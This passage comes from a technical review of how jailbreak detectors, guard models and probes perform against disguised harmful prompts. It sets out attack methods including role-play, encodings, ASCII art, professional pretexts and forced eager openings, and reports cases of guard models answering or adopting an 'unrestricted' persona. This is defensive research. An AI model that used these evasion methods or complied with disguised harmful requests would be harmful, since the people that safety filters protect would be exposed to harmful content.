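Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, rarely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when both are disguised in the same way, such as in a play. It flagged an average of 95.3% of the harmful prompts across the jailbreak tests, more than any other system, but also 81.9% of the harmless ones.

The median false positive rate on harmless wrapped prompts was 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose judges. These medians partly depend on the BET set, whose harmless prompts all contain the same sentence. On the more varied BELLS-O jailbreak set, the rates were further apart, at 52.3% and 9.2%.

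The next table compares the five detectors with two of the better judges on that set.

| System | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lakera Guard | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| LLM Guard (from Protect AI) | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| PIGuard | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 17.6% | 12.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (judge) | 83.4% | 4.4% |
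| GPT-5 mini (judge) | 72.0% | 1.1% |

LLM Guard and PIGuard were about as good as random flagging at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones here. They respond to the disguise, and flag prompts at nearly the same rate whether or not the request inside is harmful.

This partly reflects what the detectors are for. PIGuard's developers designed it to detect injected instructions, and it caught 92.1% of them on two test sets, with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no judge caught more than 69.2%. Blocking the play about egg whites might suit an operator who wants to stop every attempt to manipulate the model, but it would not suit one whose users role-play for fun.

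### Choosing a general-purpose judge

Newer or larger judges mostly raised fewer false alarms, but they seldom caught more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless wrapped prompts, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, and their detection rates were within about a percentage point of each other. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 (12.5% compared with 15.9%) but caught fewer harmful prompts (86.4% compared with 90.5%). The main exception was gpt-oss. Its larger version caught 88.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 67.3% for the smaller one, but it also raised more false alarms.

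A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Waibl and colleagues gave every judge the same short instruction, to output 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They also set each judge's reasoning to the lowest available level, to save time and money. When they tried a longer instruction on the plain prompts, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. The Claude models' low scores in BELLS-O may therefore be due as much to the instruction as to the models.

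Judges sometimes refuse instead of giving a verdict. The BELLS-O scores exclude these written refusals, but a live service has to handle them. Sonnet 4.5 gave no usable verdict on about 7% of the jailbreak prompts.

The median judge was 37 times slower than the median dedicated detector. GPT-5.4 cost about 94 cents per thousand prompts. GPT-5 mini cost about 11 cents, yet its average detection rate was only about 5 points lower, and it raised fewer false alarms. The newest judge in the comparison dates from March 2026, so current models may do better.

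### Results by category

The table below groups the BELLS-O techniques by the four categories. "Rough" marks techniques that only partly match a category. Each cell gives the median share of harmful prompts flagged, then the median share of harmless prompts flagged.

| Category | Technique | Fit | 14 judges | 5 detectors |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pretending | Psychological techniques, including role-play and nested scenes | Rough | 85.9% / 16.8% | 70.5% / 70.0% |
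| Attention shifting | Request at the end of harmless questions and answers | Rough | 91.7% / 0.5% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Attention shifting | Request in the middle of harmless questions and answers | Rough | 89.4% / 1.0% | 6.5% / 5.0% |
| Privilege escalation | Text laid out like a policy file or other structured data | Rough | 96.2% / 43.5% | 89.4% / 82.0% |
| Syntactic transformation | Encodings | Close | 91.4% / 2.1% | 54.7% / 43.0% |
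| Syntactic transformation | Rare languages | Close | 80.2% / 0.0% | 16.6% / 8.1% |
| Syntactic transformation | Broken-up words | Close | 91.0% / 0.5% | 38.4% / 51.0% |
| Syntactic transformation | ASCII art | Close | 10.1% / 0.5% | 43.1% / 44.0% |
| None | Nonsense suffix | None | 90.8% / 0.0% | 10.3% / 4.0% |

The pretending row also covers appeals to authority and social pressure. A judge's false alarms would bother ordinary users most in this row, since many people enjoy role-play. GPT-5 mini did well on both harmful and harmless scenes, flagging 92.4% of the harmful ones and 7% of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard flagged 99.2% of the harmful scenes but also 94% of the harmless ones.

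The two attention-shifting techniques are only loosely related to the text continuation and translation tricks from JailbreakChat. For example, a student might ask how to store flour, how to sharpen a knife, what the secret dessert is and how to clean an oven, with answers already filled in for every question except the one about the dessert, which stands in for the harmful question. Most judges found the harmful question easily, but its position strongly affected some of them. Mistral Large 3 flagged 88.2% of these prompts when the harmful question came last and 32.4% when it came earlier. Most detectors missed nearly all of these prompts, probably because the format looks ordinary.

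BELLS-O does not directly test privilege escalation, but some of the structured files in that row include rules telling the model to ignore its training. Judges flagged almost every harmful request in these files and 43.5% of the harmless ones. Flagging the harmless requests is partly defensible, because a reasonable person might also flag a message that orders the model to drop its safeguards, whatever else it asks.

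Wu and colleagues found that syntactic transformation was the hardest category for their probe. Among the BELLS-O judges, this holds only for ASCII art and, to a lesser extent, rare languages. Most judges handled encodings about as well as role-play, with some odd exceptions. For example, GPT-5 mini flagged 29.0% of the harmful encoded prompts, while the cheaper GPT-5 nano flagged 93.6%.

ASCII art uses rows of printed characters to draw the letters of the request. Across all 19 systems, the median detection rate was 11.6%, and 17 caught less than half of the harmful pictures. Of the other two, LLM Guard flagged every picture, harmful or harmless, and PIGuard flagged 90% of the harmful ones and 88% of the harmless ones.

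These misses could matter less than they seem to, because if the host model can't read the pictures either, a student who sends one won't learn anything about the dessert. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether a host model can read them. The misses are dangerous if the host model can read pictures that the classifier can't.

Combining disguises mainly increased the judges' false alarms. On the BET set, their median false positive rate was 2.8% for prompts with one building block, 5.6% for pairs and 23.2% for combinations of three or more. The corresponding detection rates were 85.3%, 88.6% and 88.5%.

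### Templates from the internet

The dedicated detectors did better than the judges on the public templates collected by Shen and colleagues, with a median detection rate of 91.8% against 73.1%. The difference between datasets was largest for Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version flagged 93.1% of these templates but only 17.6% of the harmful prompts in the BELLS-O jailbreak set.

Some of this difference comes from the labels, which count every template in the collection as a jailbreak, even if it contains no harmful request. BELLS-O gives no false positive rate for this collection because nobody has verified that the collection's other prompts are harmless.

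Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using 1,000 prompts in which Shen and colleagues' templates already contained forbidden questions. They also tested 100 requests that DrAttack, an automatic method, had broken into less obvious parts, and 315 harmful requests in Bengali. The table shows the share of prompts that each guardrail let through. SmoothLLM and the gradient-based guardrails were protecting Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

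| Guardrail | How it judges a prompt | Internet templates | Split-up requests | Bengali |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard | Small trained classifier | 0.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| GuardReasoner | Guard model that reasons in writing first | 0.9% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 3.3% | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Gradient Cuff | Gradients related to the host model's refusals | 5.8% | 13.0% | 14.9% |
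| SmoothLLM | Host model's replies to randomly altered copies | 26.1% | 66.0% | 57.5% |
| SelfDefend, direct | Second language model looks for harm | 26.7% | 59.0% | 75.2% |
| SelfDefend, intent | Second language model summarises the aim first | 28.5% | 13.0% | 58.4% |
| Llama Guard (first version) | Guard model | 56.3% | 84.0% | 95.2% |
| GradSafe | Gradients of the host model | 59.9% | 42.0% | 91.7% |
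| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable strings of words | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Prompt Guard caught all of the internet templates but missed nearly everything else, so an operator who tested it only on templates from forums would greatly overestimate how much it catches. The perplexity filter was useless here because it detects the gibberish that some automatic attacks add to a prompt, and templates are fluent text.

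Three of the guard models also have versions that check the host model's reply. Their miss rates of 6.1% for Llama Guard, 2.3% for GuardReasoner and 2.0% for WildGuard are not comparable with those in the table, because Llama 3 gave harmful replies to only 7.8% of the template prompts even without a guardrail. Llama Guard reduced this to 6.1% when it checked replies and to 6.2% when it checked prompts, so the two versions gave almost the same protection despite miss rates of 6.1% and 56.3% respectively.

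Wang and colleagues measured false positives only on ordinary prompts and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, all without templates. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) used the same two kinds of prompt, and Llama Guard flagged 33 of 1,805, or 1.8%. Neither test shows whether a classifier would flag a harmless request inside a template, such as the play about egg whites.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test that includes Llama Guard 4. An attack counted as caught if a system flagged either the prompt or the reply.

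| System | AIM (pretending) | Developer mode (privilege escalation) | Base64 (syntactic transformation) | Combined attack | WildJailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 55.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 49.0% | 64.8% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 54.0% |
| GuardrailAgent | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 87.5% |

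Prompt Guard, which checks only prompts, again caught every copy of two famous templates and none of the encoded requests. OpenAI's service also missed all the Base64 requests. GuardrailAgent, the researchers' own system, compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. They filled the store from widely used datasets before the test, so GuardrailAgent's perfect scores on AIM and developer mode are unsurprising. Its 87.5% score on WildJailbreak, where the wording varies, better indicates how it might handle an unfamiliar template.

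Of the 1,000 harmless prompts in this test, 100 are role-plays. This is better than none, but a system could flag all 100 and still have a false positive rate of just 10%.

### New prompts with a professional pretext

A student could also pose as a food-safety inspector and ask what the school will serve at the competition. This message fits none of the four categories, and a real inspector might write the same thing.

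*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compares ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones that Young wrote for the study, many with business or research pretexts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

Diagrams in the same paper show a fall from 91% to 24%, but no model in the results has both scores. The 91% matches Qwen3Guard's score on the public prompts, which actually fell by 57 points on the new prompts. The 24% matches Nemotron-Safety-8B's score on the new prompts, down from 64.8% on the public ones.

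The business pretexts were the most effective. Across all models, 87.3% of these prompts got through, compared with 45.9% of the older jailbreaks from the internet. But there were only 28 business prompts, and Young wrote them expecting them to succeed.

Some of the prompts that the models "missed" also look harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. A guard model that allows both questions is arguably right, but the test counts it as wrong. Young reports that annotators showed high agreement on the labels, but they can agree on a standard that most operators would find too strict.

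The scoring also favors models that flag too much. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are labeled "harmful", so a classifier that flagged everything would be 93% accurate. The two models with the smallest drops in accuracy, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, each got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. They were only 56.2% and 60.9% accurate on the public prompts, so their small drops are a weak reason to choose them.

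The new prompts also make different requests, rather than adding a pretext to the public ones. The test can't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the pretexts, the subjects, the labels or earlier training on the public prompts. The result is still a good reason to distrust a high score on public templates, because Qwen3Guard's accuracy on the new prompts would be only about 67% even if half of its apparent misses were labelling mistakes.

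Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its outputs and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one case, Nemotron adopted the unrestricted character that the template described. Young considers this a new route to harmful content, but most services would use only a guard model's verdict and never show its text to the user, so for them the practical problem is the missing verdict.

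### When a disguise makes detection more likely

Some guard models flag harmful prompts more often after an attacker disguises them. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied four automatic jailbreak methods to harmful requests, some general and some written in the technical language of finance, medicine or law. The detection rates of Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard rose after some of the disguises, including one that uses ciphers.

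Llama Guard 3's performance on plain prompts helps to explain this. Its F1 score was 98.9% on a general set of harmful requests but 71.1% on the specialised ones, which left much more room for improvement. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for risk, and a guard model that doesn't recognise the term may miss a plain request for help in hiding one.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the guard models missed the harm in the original request and then reacted to the obvious form of the jailbreak. If so, their result is compatible with the losses in other tests. Let s be the share of disguised prompts that a classifier flags for their form alone, and d the share of the remaining harmful ones in which it still detects the harm. Then

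share of disguised harmful prompts flagged = s + (1 − s)d

share of disguised harmless prompts flagged = s

The second line assumes that the classifier never flags a harmless request because of its content. The table applies the formula to an invented classifier. This classifier flags 60% of prompts in a conspicuous template because of their form, and none for that reason in an inconspicuous template. Either template reduces its detection of harm from 95% to 40% for everyday requests and from 50% to 20% for specialised ones.

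| Request | Plain | Conspicuous template | Inconspicuous template |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful, everyday | 95% | 76% | 40% |
| Harmful, specialised | 50% | 68% | 20% |
| Harmless | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The same template lowers detection of the everyday requests and raises detection of the specialised ones, even though the classifier has become worse at recognising both. The higher detection comes with a false positive rate of 60%. A professional pretext is closer to the last column, because nothing about its form shows that it is a disguise.

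Choi and colleagues did not put harmless requests through the jailbreak methods in this experiment, so they couldn't test their explanation directly. The BELLS-O results support it for one judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 74.0% of the plain harmful prompts and 97.9% of the encoded harmful ones, but also 81.0% of the harmless encoded prompts.

Llama Guard 4 may be doing the same thing in the test by Chang and colleagues. It flagged all the Base64 requests but only about half of those in the AIM template, which leaves the question in plain words. A model that decoded the Base64 and judged the question probably wouldn't do so much better on the encoded version. The harmless prompts in the test were ordinary instructions and role-plays, so the results don't show how many innocent Base64 messages Llama Guard 4 would have flagged.

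## Why do the disguises mislead classifiers?

BeaverDam-7B was less accurate when questions were wrapped in jailbreak templates, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the templates had interfered with how it classified the answers. That inference is reasonable, but several different weaknesses could have produced the same figures. Attempts to explain the errors usually start from a theory about chat models, not classifiers.

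### Two failures of safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why chat models still give forbidden answers after safety training.

*Competing objectives* arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, a student might tell the cookery assistant to begin its reply with "Of course! The secret dessert is". The instruction looks harmless, and a refusal would be very unlikely to follow those words.

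Wei and colleagues tested this idea on 32 harmful prompts. When they told GPT-4 to start with an eager opening, it gave forbidden content for 22% of them, compared with 6% when the required opening was just "Hello!". When they told it not to apologise or use other habits of refusal, the rate was 25%, and when they reversed those rules, it was 0%.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. A model may therefore learn to read Base64 without learning to refuse requests written in it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of the Base64 prompts, mostly because it couldn't understand them. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more vulnerable because it could understand the prompts, and it gave forbidden content for 34% of them.

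Wei and colleagues call this confirmation indirect because they had no access to the inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failures as a hypothesis.

Mismatched generalisation carries over to moderation classifiers, because every trained classifier has learned from some kinds of text and not others. Competing objectives mostly don't carry over, because a small classifier only outputs a label and has no training in helpfulness for an attacker to exploit. General-purpose judges and some guard models are partial exceptions. They are built on models that follow instructions, so a template can sometimes make them answer a prompt instead of labelling it. Probes are exposed indirectly, since a conflict between the host model's objectives can change the activations they read.

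Four explanations fit the results for classifiers, and more than one can apply to the same template.

| Explanation | Category it fits best | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text is unlike the training data, and the request is a small part of it | Attention shifting | Experiments on undisguised requests |
| The classifier has learned the form of attacks instead of harmful intent | Privilege escalation and well-known role-plays | Experiments with harmless rewrites; error rates on templates |
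| The classifier can't decode text that the host model can | Syntactic transformation | Comparisons between chat models |
| The setting makes the correct label uncertain | Pretending | Disagreements over labels |

### Unfamiliar text and small requests

Even a change of dataset can make a classifier fail. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out questions from the same datasets. The researchers then tested them on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from a different source.

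| Host model | Accuracy on familiar datasets | HarmBench requests caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 21.0% |

The probes in this table were trained on harmful examples from BeaverTails. Probes trained on the forbidden questions of Shen and colleagues did even worse, catching between 0% and 7.5% of HarmBench. Larger host models didn't help.

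None of these requests was in a template, so the experiment shows that unfamiliar text alone can greatly reduce accuracy. A template makes a request even less familiar. But the experiment may exaggerate how much information the probes lacked. They still labelled most new harmless instructions correctly, so they may have misclassified the harmful requests only because the threshold was badly placed. Accuracy alone can't show whether the threshold or missing information caused the errors.

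A request is also harder to detect when it makes up only, say, 2% of a long prompt, because the surrounding text affects the classifier's output too. Attention shifting makes this worse by giving that text an ordinary purpose. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) offers some support from measurements inside chat models. Of the jailbreaks it compared, poems and *distractors*, which place a request among unrelated ones, tended to cause the largest drop in a model's internal signal of harmfulness at the end of the instruction.

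They weren't the most successful jailbreaks, however, so a weaker signal doesn't guarantee that the host model will comply. A probe that relies on this signal could still miss the request.

Length alone is probably not the main cause. In the test by She and colleagues, adding Wikipedia passages beyond the first made little difference. In BELLS-O, Mistral Large 3 missed many more harmful questions when they came earlier in a list. A test to isolate the effect of length would keep the request and its position fixed and vary only the amount of harmless text around it.

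### Form instead of intent

A classifier can also learn the wrong pattern from its training data. Suppose every harmful example in the cookery school's training set is a "how to" question and every harmless one is a request for a summary. A classifier could get a perfect score on this set by flagging every "how to" question, but it would then flag a student who asks how to make bread.

*False Sense of Security* tests whether the probes detect harm. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each question with something innocent but kept its grammar and length. If the probes had detected harm, they should have allowed the new questions. GPT-4o then reworded these harmless questions so that they no longer followed the originals' pattern. The table shows the results for questions from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

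| Host model | Harmless questions flagged, original form | Harmless questions flagged, reworded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The content was harmless in both columns, so the form must account for most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process.

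The researchers also trained a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and it usually scored above 95% on the familiar datasets. This shows that a classifier can score highly on these datasets without understanding harm, though it doesn't prove that the probes used the same clues. The probes' harmless training examples came from general collections of instructions, so the probes could tell them from the harmful ones by form alone. A probe trained on harmful and harmless questions of the same form might have learned a better way to detect harm.

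Waibl and colleagues say that specialised jailbreak detectors "key on adversarial form rather than harmful intent". They infer this from false alarms on harmless prompts wrapped in templates, and the inference is strongest for LLM Guard and PIGuard. But nobody removed features of the text one at a time, so we don't know which ones the detectors used.

Chat models can have the same problem. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless control prompt in the same templates.

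A classifier that learns the form of attacks will flag harmless requests in a familiar disguise and miss harmful ones in a new disguise. If the disguises were merely unfamiliar to it, we would expect only the misses. Prompt Guard 2 fits the first explanation quite well, since it flagged most templates from the internet but few of the newly made prompts in BELLS-O. Privilege escalation is especially easy to detect by its form because its claims are so unusual, but a classifier that depends on those claims will miss an attacker who words them differently.

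### Text that only the host model can decode

A filter can't assess a request it can't decode, so Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They call this *safety-capability parity*.

The same problem affects output classifiers, because the attacker can ask for an encoded reply, which the classifier would also have to decode. Encoding only the request gave a 9% success rate on GPT-4, encoding only the reply gave 6%, and encoding both gave 34%.

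The gap between what a model can read and what its filter can read may widen even if the filter stays the same. In 2023, GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 62% of requests in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Wei and colleagues warned that a later model might read it reliably. If the cookery school upgrades its assistant but keeps its old filter, students may be able to use ciphers that the old assistant couldn't follow. Students can also ask a model to suggest ciphers. When the researchers asked models to disguise prompts in a way they could understand, GPT-4 came up with Spanish written with digits in place of letters, and Claude came up with Base64, an existing encoding.

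This explanation is almost certainly right for keyword rules, but it is less clear how much it explains the misses of guard models and judges. Most general-purpose judges in BELLS-O handled encodings well, so they could apparently decode them. A direct test would first check which encodings a classifier can translate, then compare its miss rates on those it can and can't translate. Neither Waibl and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues ran such a test.

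Legilimens's results are harder to explain because it is a probe that reads the host model's activations. If the host model can decode a request, the probe should have some access to the decoded meaning, yet Legilimens did worst on syntactic transformation. Perhaps the small host models couldn't decode the requests it missed, in which case many of the misses were harmless. Or perhaps the models decoded them, but the meaning had little effect on the activations that the probe read. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the host models understood the prompts, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

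### Settings that make the label uncertain

Some disguised requests have no label that everybody would accept, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether the food-safety inspector is genuine or whether the dessert in a play is invented. The other explanations apply only when there is a correct label for the classifier to miss.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats phrases such as "for research" and "for educational purposes" as examples of competing objectives, because they strengthen a chat model's tendency to help. A classifier's verdict on a request containing such a phrase can be correct for one operator and wrong for another, because operators may have different policies on detailed questions from researchers.

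Test designers often avoid borderline requests. Waibl and colleagues, for example, left them out of the set from which they built their jailbreak prompts. Some guard models have a separate category for these requests. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. This suits a test that needs two labels, but an operator might prefer to send such requests to a human moderator.

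Wei and colleagues warn that even skilled human labellers may struggle with obfuscated prompts and replies unless they have help. If they mislabel some training examples, a classifier will learn those mistakes.

There is good evidence that people disagree about labels, but little evidence that disguises increase this disagreement. Researchers could test this by asking several people to label the same requests with and without a professional or fictional setting. If people agreed less when the setting was included, some of the measured loss would come from the labels rather than the classifier. More training would not remove that part unless the operator first wrote a clearer policy.

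### Does the host model still register the harm?

A host model that answers a disguised request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it without refusing. Researchers study this by comparing activations. They average a model's activations over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

harmfulness direction = mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts

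The result is a direction in activation space. If a new prompt's activations lie far along it, the model is processing the prompt much as it processes harmful ones. The same method gives a refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that harmfulness and refusal are different directions in a model's activations. When they pushed the activations along the harmfulness direction, the model interpreted harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that interpretation. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

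In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied pretending in more detail. They wrote four templates with professional settings, such as a military briefing and a historical case study, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. Across four open models, average refusal rates on the harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without a template and from 0% to 10.4% with one.

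The researchers then measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the template. Let p be the difference for plain requests and w the difference for wrapped ones. Their score is

score = (w · p) / (p · p)

where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means that it has vanished along that direction. The table gives the scores in the later layers of three models.

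| Where the researchers measured | Template removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | not given |
| Where the reply begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

When role-play worked, the models still showed most of the difference between harmful requests and their harmless counterparts while reading the request, but little of it remained where the reply began. The harmless counterparts used the same templates, so the scores don't simply reflect the presence of a role-play.

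Interventions support a causal role for the second position. Restoring the missing difference there brought refusals back, in some settings for every request. Removing it from plain harmful prompts stopped the model from refusing in up to 96.8% of cases. These tests used the same requests to calculate the edit and to measure its effect, so the results may look better than they would on new requests. In later tests on separate requests, edits also changed refusals, but some were indiscriminate. One raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87.4 percentage points.

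The templates' parts also depended on each other. Adding a scenario to a template that already had task instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to both raised it by only 12.4. A conspicuous persona may therefore matter less than the instructions around it, at least in these four templates.

In the main conditions, the plain prompts included a short system message and the wrapped ones didn't, which weakens the comparison. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, so the missing message probably doesn't explain all of it.

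In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's parameters that most supported harmful answers. The models then produced far less harmful content under jailbreaks but could still largely detect harmful requests and explain the danger. Recognising harm and producing it therefore depend on partly different parameters, so a model that complies has not necessarily failed to recognise the harm.

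### Do different jailbreaks act in the same way?

Role-play is only one kind of disguise. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared successful attacks of three kinds: DAN, PAIR (which uses a language model to rewrite the request) and CodeAttack (which hides the request in computer code). They measured the signals while the model read the prompt and while it replied. The table summarises the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

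| Attack | Harmfulness signal in prompt | Refusal signal in prompt | Harmfulness signal in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The model often represented its own answer as harmful even when it hadn't represented the prompt that way, but by then it had already begun to comply. The results may overstate how strong this harm signal would be for a probe in actual use, because the researchers measured each attack at the point in the reply where its signal peaked.

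*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang et al., 2026) seems to contradict part of this. Its probes read the last token of the prompt in five older models. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers, but classified DeepInception prompts, which use nested fictional scenes, as safe at every layer.

The position of the probes may explain the difference. The directions that He and colleagues found corresponded partly to words such as "Sure" and "Sorry", so the probes may have detected an upcoming refusal as much as harm. PAIR kept its refusal signal in the experiment by Chua and colleagues, so such a probe would score it as harmful. The low score for DeepInception also fits the finding that role-play weakens the signal where the reply begins. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the two papers used different models.

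He and colleagues also looked for components that different jailbreaks affect in common. In Llama 2 7B, they identified one *attention head* (a component that combines information from different parts of a text) that strongly promoted refusal and another that promoted agreement. They say that all seven jailbreaks they tested weakened the first and strengthened the second, but their figures show less uniform effects. On a scale where plain harmful prompts score 1, the refusal head scored 0.10 under DeepInception and almost exactly 1 under PAIR. PAIR instead raised the agreement head from about 0 to 0.98, so the attacks acted on the same small set of components in different ways.

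Different models also share weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on 20 open models. Strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Training one model to imitate another's harmless replies made the two more similar and increased transfer.

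Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. The imitation experiment provides causal evidence for this, although imitation training may change more than similarity. If they are right, a guard model built from the same family as the host model could share some of its weaknesses. This is worth testing because their experiments covered only chat models.

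### What this means for probes

These results explain why a probe can be better or worse than a classifier that reads text. If the host model still represents a request as harmful inside a role-play, a probe can use that signal even when the model complies. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal, and it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B across jailbreak methods.

A probe trained only on plain prompts may learn to detect refusal instead of harm. Host models refuse most plain harmful requests, so harm and refusal nearly always occur together in the training data, and a probe that detects refusal could score almost perfectly on plain prompts. It would then fail on DAN, which suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal in place.

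Where a probe reads the activations also matters. For input moderation, Legilimens reads those that produce the first token of the reply, close to where Chowdhury and colleagues found the signal weakest. Reading at the request would work better for role-play, but the researchers knew where each request was, and a probe would have to search the whole of a student's message. For attacks like PAIR and CodeAttack, it might find little signal until the host model had started to answer.

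Even if harmful and harmless prompts still differ clearly on average, the two groups can overlap so much that individual prompts are hard to classify. He et al. add that a probe's success in separating the groups doesn't show that the model itself uses the difference when deciding whether to refuse.

Jailbreaks may leave a signal of their own. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text, jailbreak inputs formed a group separate from both harmless inputs and refused ones. A probe could learn to detect that group, but it might also flag harmless requests that use the same disguises.

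## What makes moderation more robust, and at what cost?

A classifier that flagged every message would catch every disguised request, so a high detection rate means little until we know its price. Wang and colleagues therefore score a guardrail on the attacks it lets through, the harmless prompts it blocks, and the time and memory it adds. They define the added time as

extra delay = response time with the guardrail − response time without it

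An operator can run an input classifier while the host model prepares its reply, so the extra delay can be shorter than the classifier's running time. Better training data adds no delay.

### Training on disguised examples

Wu and colleagues trained Legilimens with and without rewriting 20% of the harmful training prompts as jailbreaks. The table compares the two versions on the combined test with templates. The last column is calculated from their accuracy figures.

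| Host model | Accuracy without rewriting | Accuracy with rewriting | Share of errors removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGLM3 | 96.8% | 98.2% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 94.7% | 97.3% | 50% |
| Falcon | 95.4% | 98.8% | 73% |
| Dolly | 85.6% | 94.0% | 58% |
| Vicuna | 89.6% | 93.9% | 41% |

Rewriting removed at least two-fifths of the errors on every host. The gains range from 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and some look small because Legilimens was already accurate.

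It helped even more against attacks that adapt. Wu and colleagues attacked Vicuna with PAIR and with TAP, a later refinement of PAIR. For each request, a small language model revised the prompt up to 60 times with PAIR or 70 times with TAP, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt worked. The table gives the success rates, as judged by GPT-4.

| Attack | Requests | No classifier | Legilimens without rewriting | Legilimens with rewriting |
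|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 30 from BeaverTails | 93.3% | 53.3% | 3.3% |
| PAIR | 50 from AdvBench | 100.0% | 68.0% | 12.0% |
| TAP | 30 from BeaverTails | 93.3% | 40.0% | 3.3% |
| TAP | 50 from AdvBench | 96.0% | 66.0% | 16.0% |

When people checked the first row, they counted fewer successes without a classifier (73.3%) and without rewriting (36.7%), but the same 3.3% with rewriting.

The 3.3% rate is one success in 30, so the true rate could be as high as about 17%. The attacking model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, and a current model would probably find more prompts that work.

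Wu and colleagues rewrote only harmful prompts, so every disguised prompt in their training data was harmful. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting disguises, which would cause false alarms on disguised harmless prompts. The combined test couldn't measure these false alarms because its harmless prompts were undisguised.

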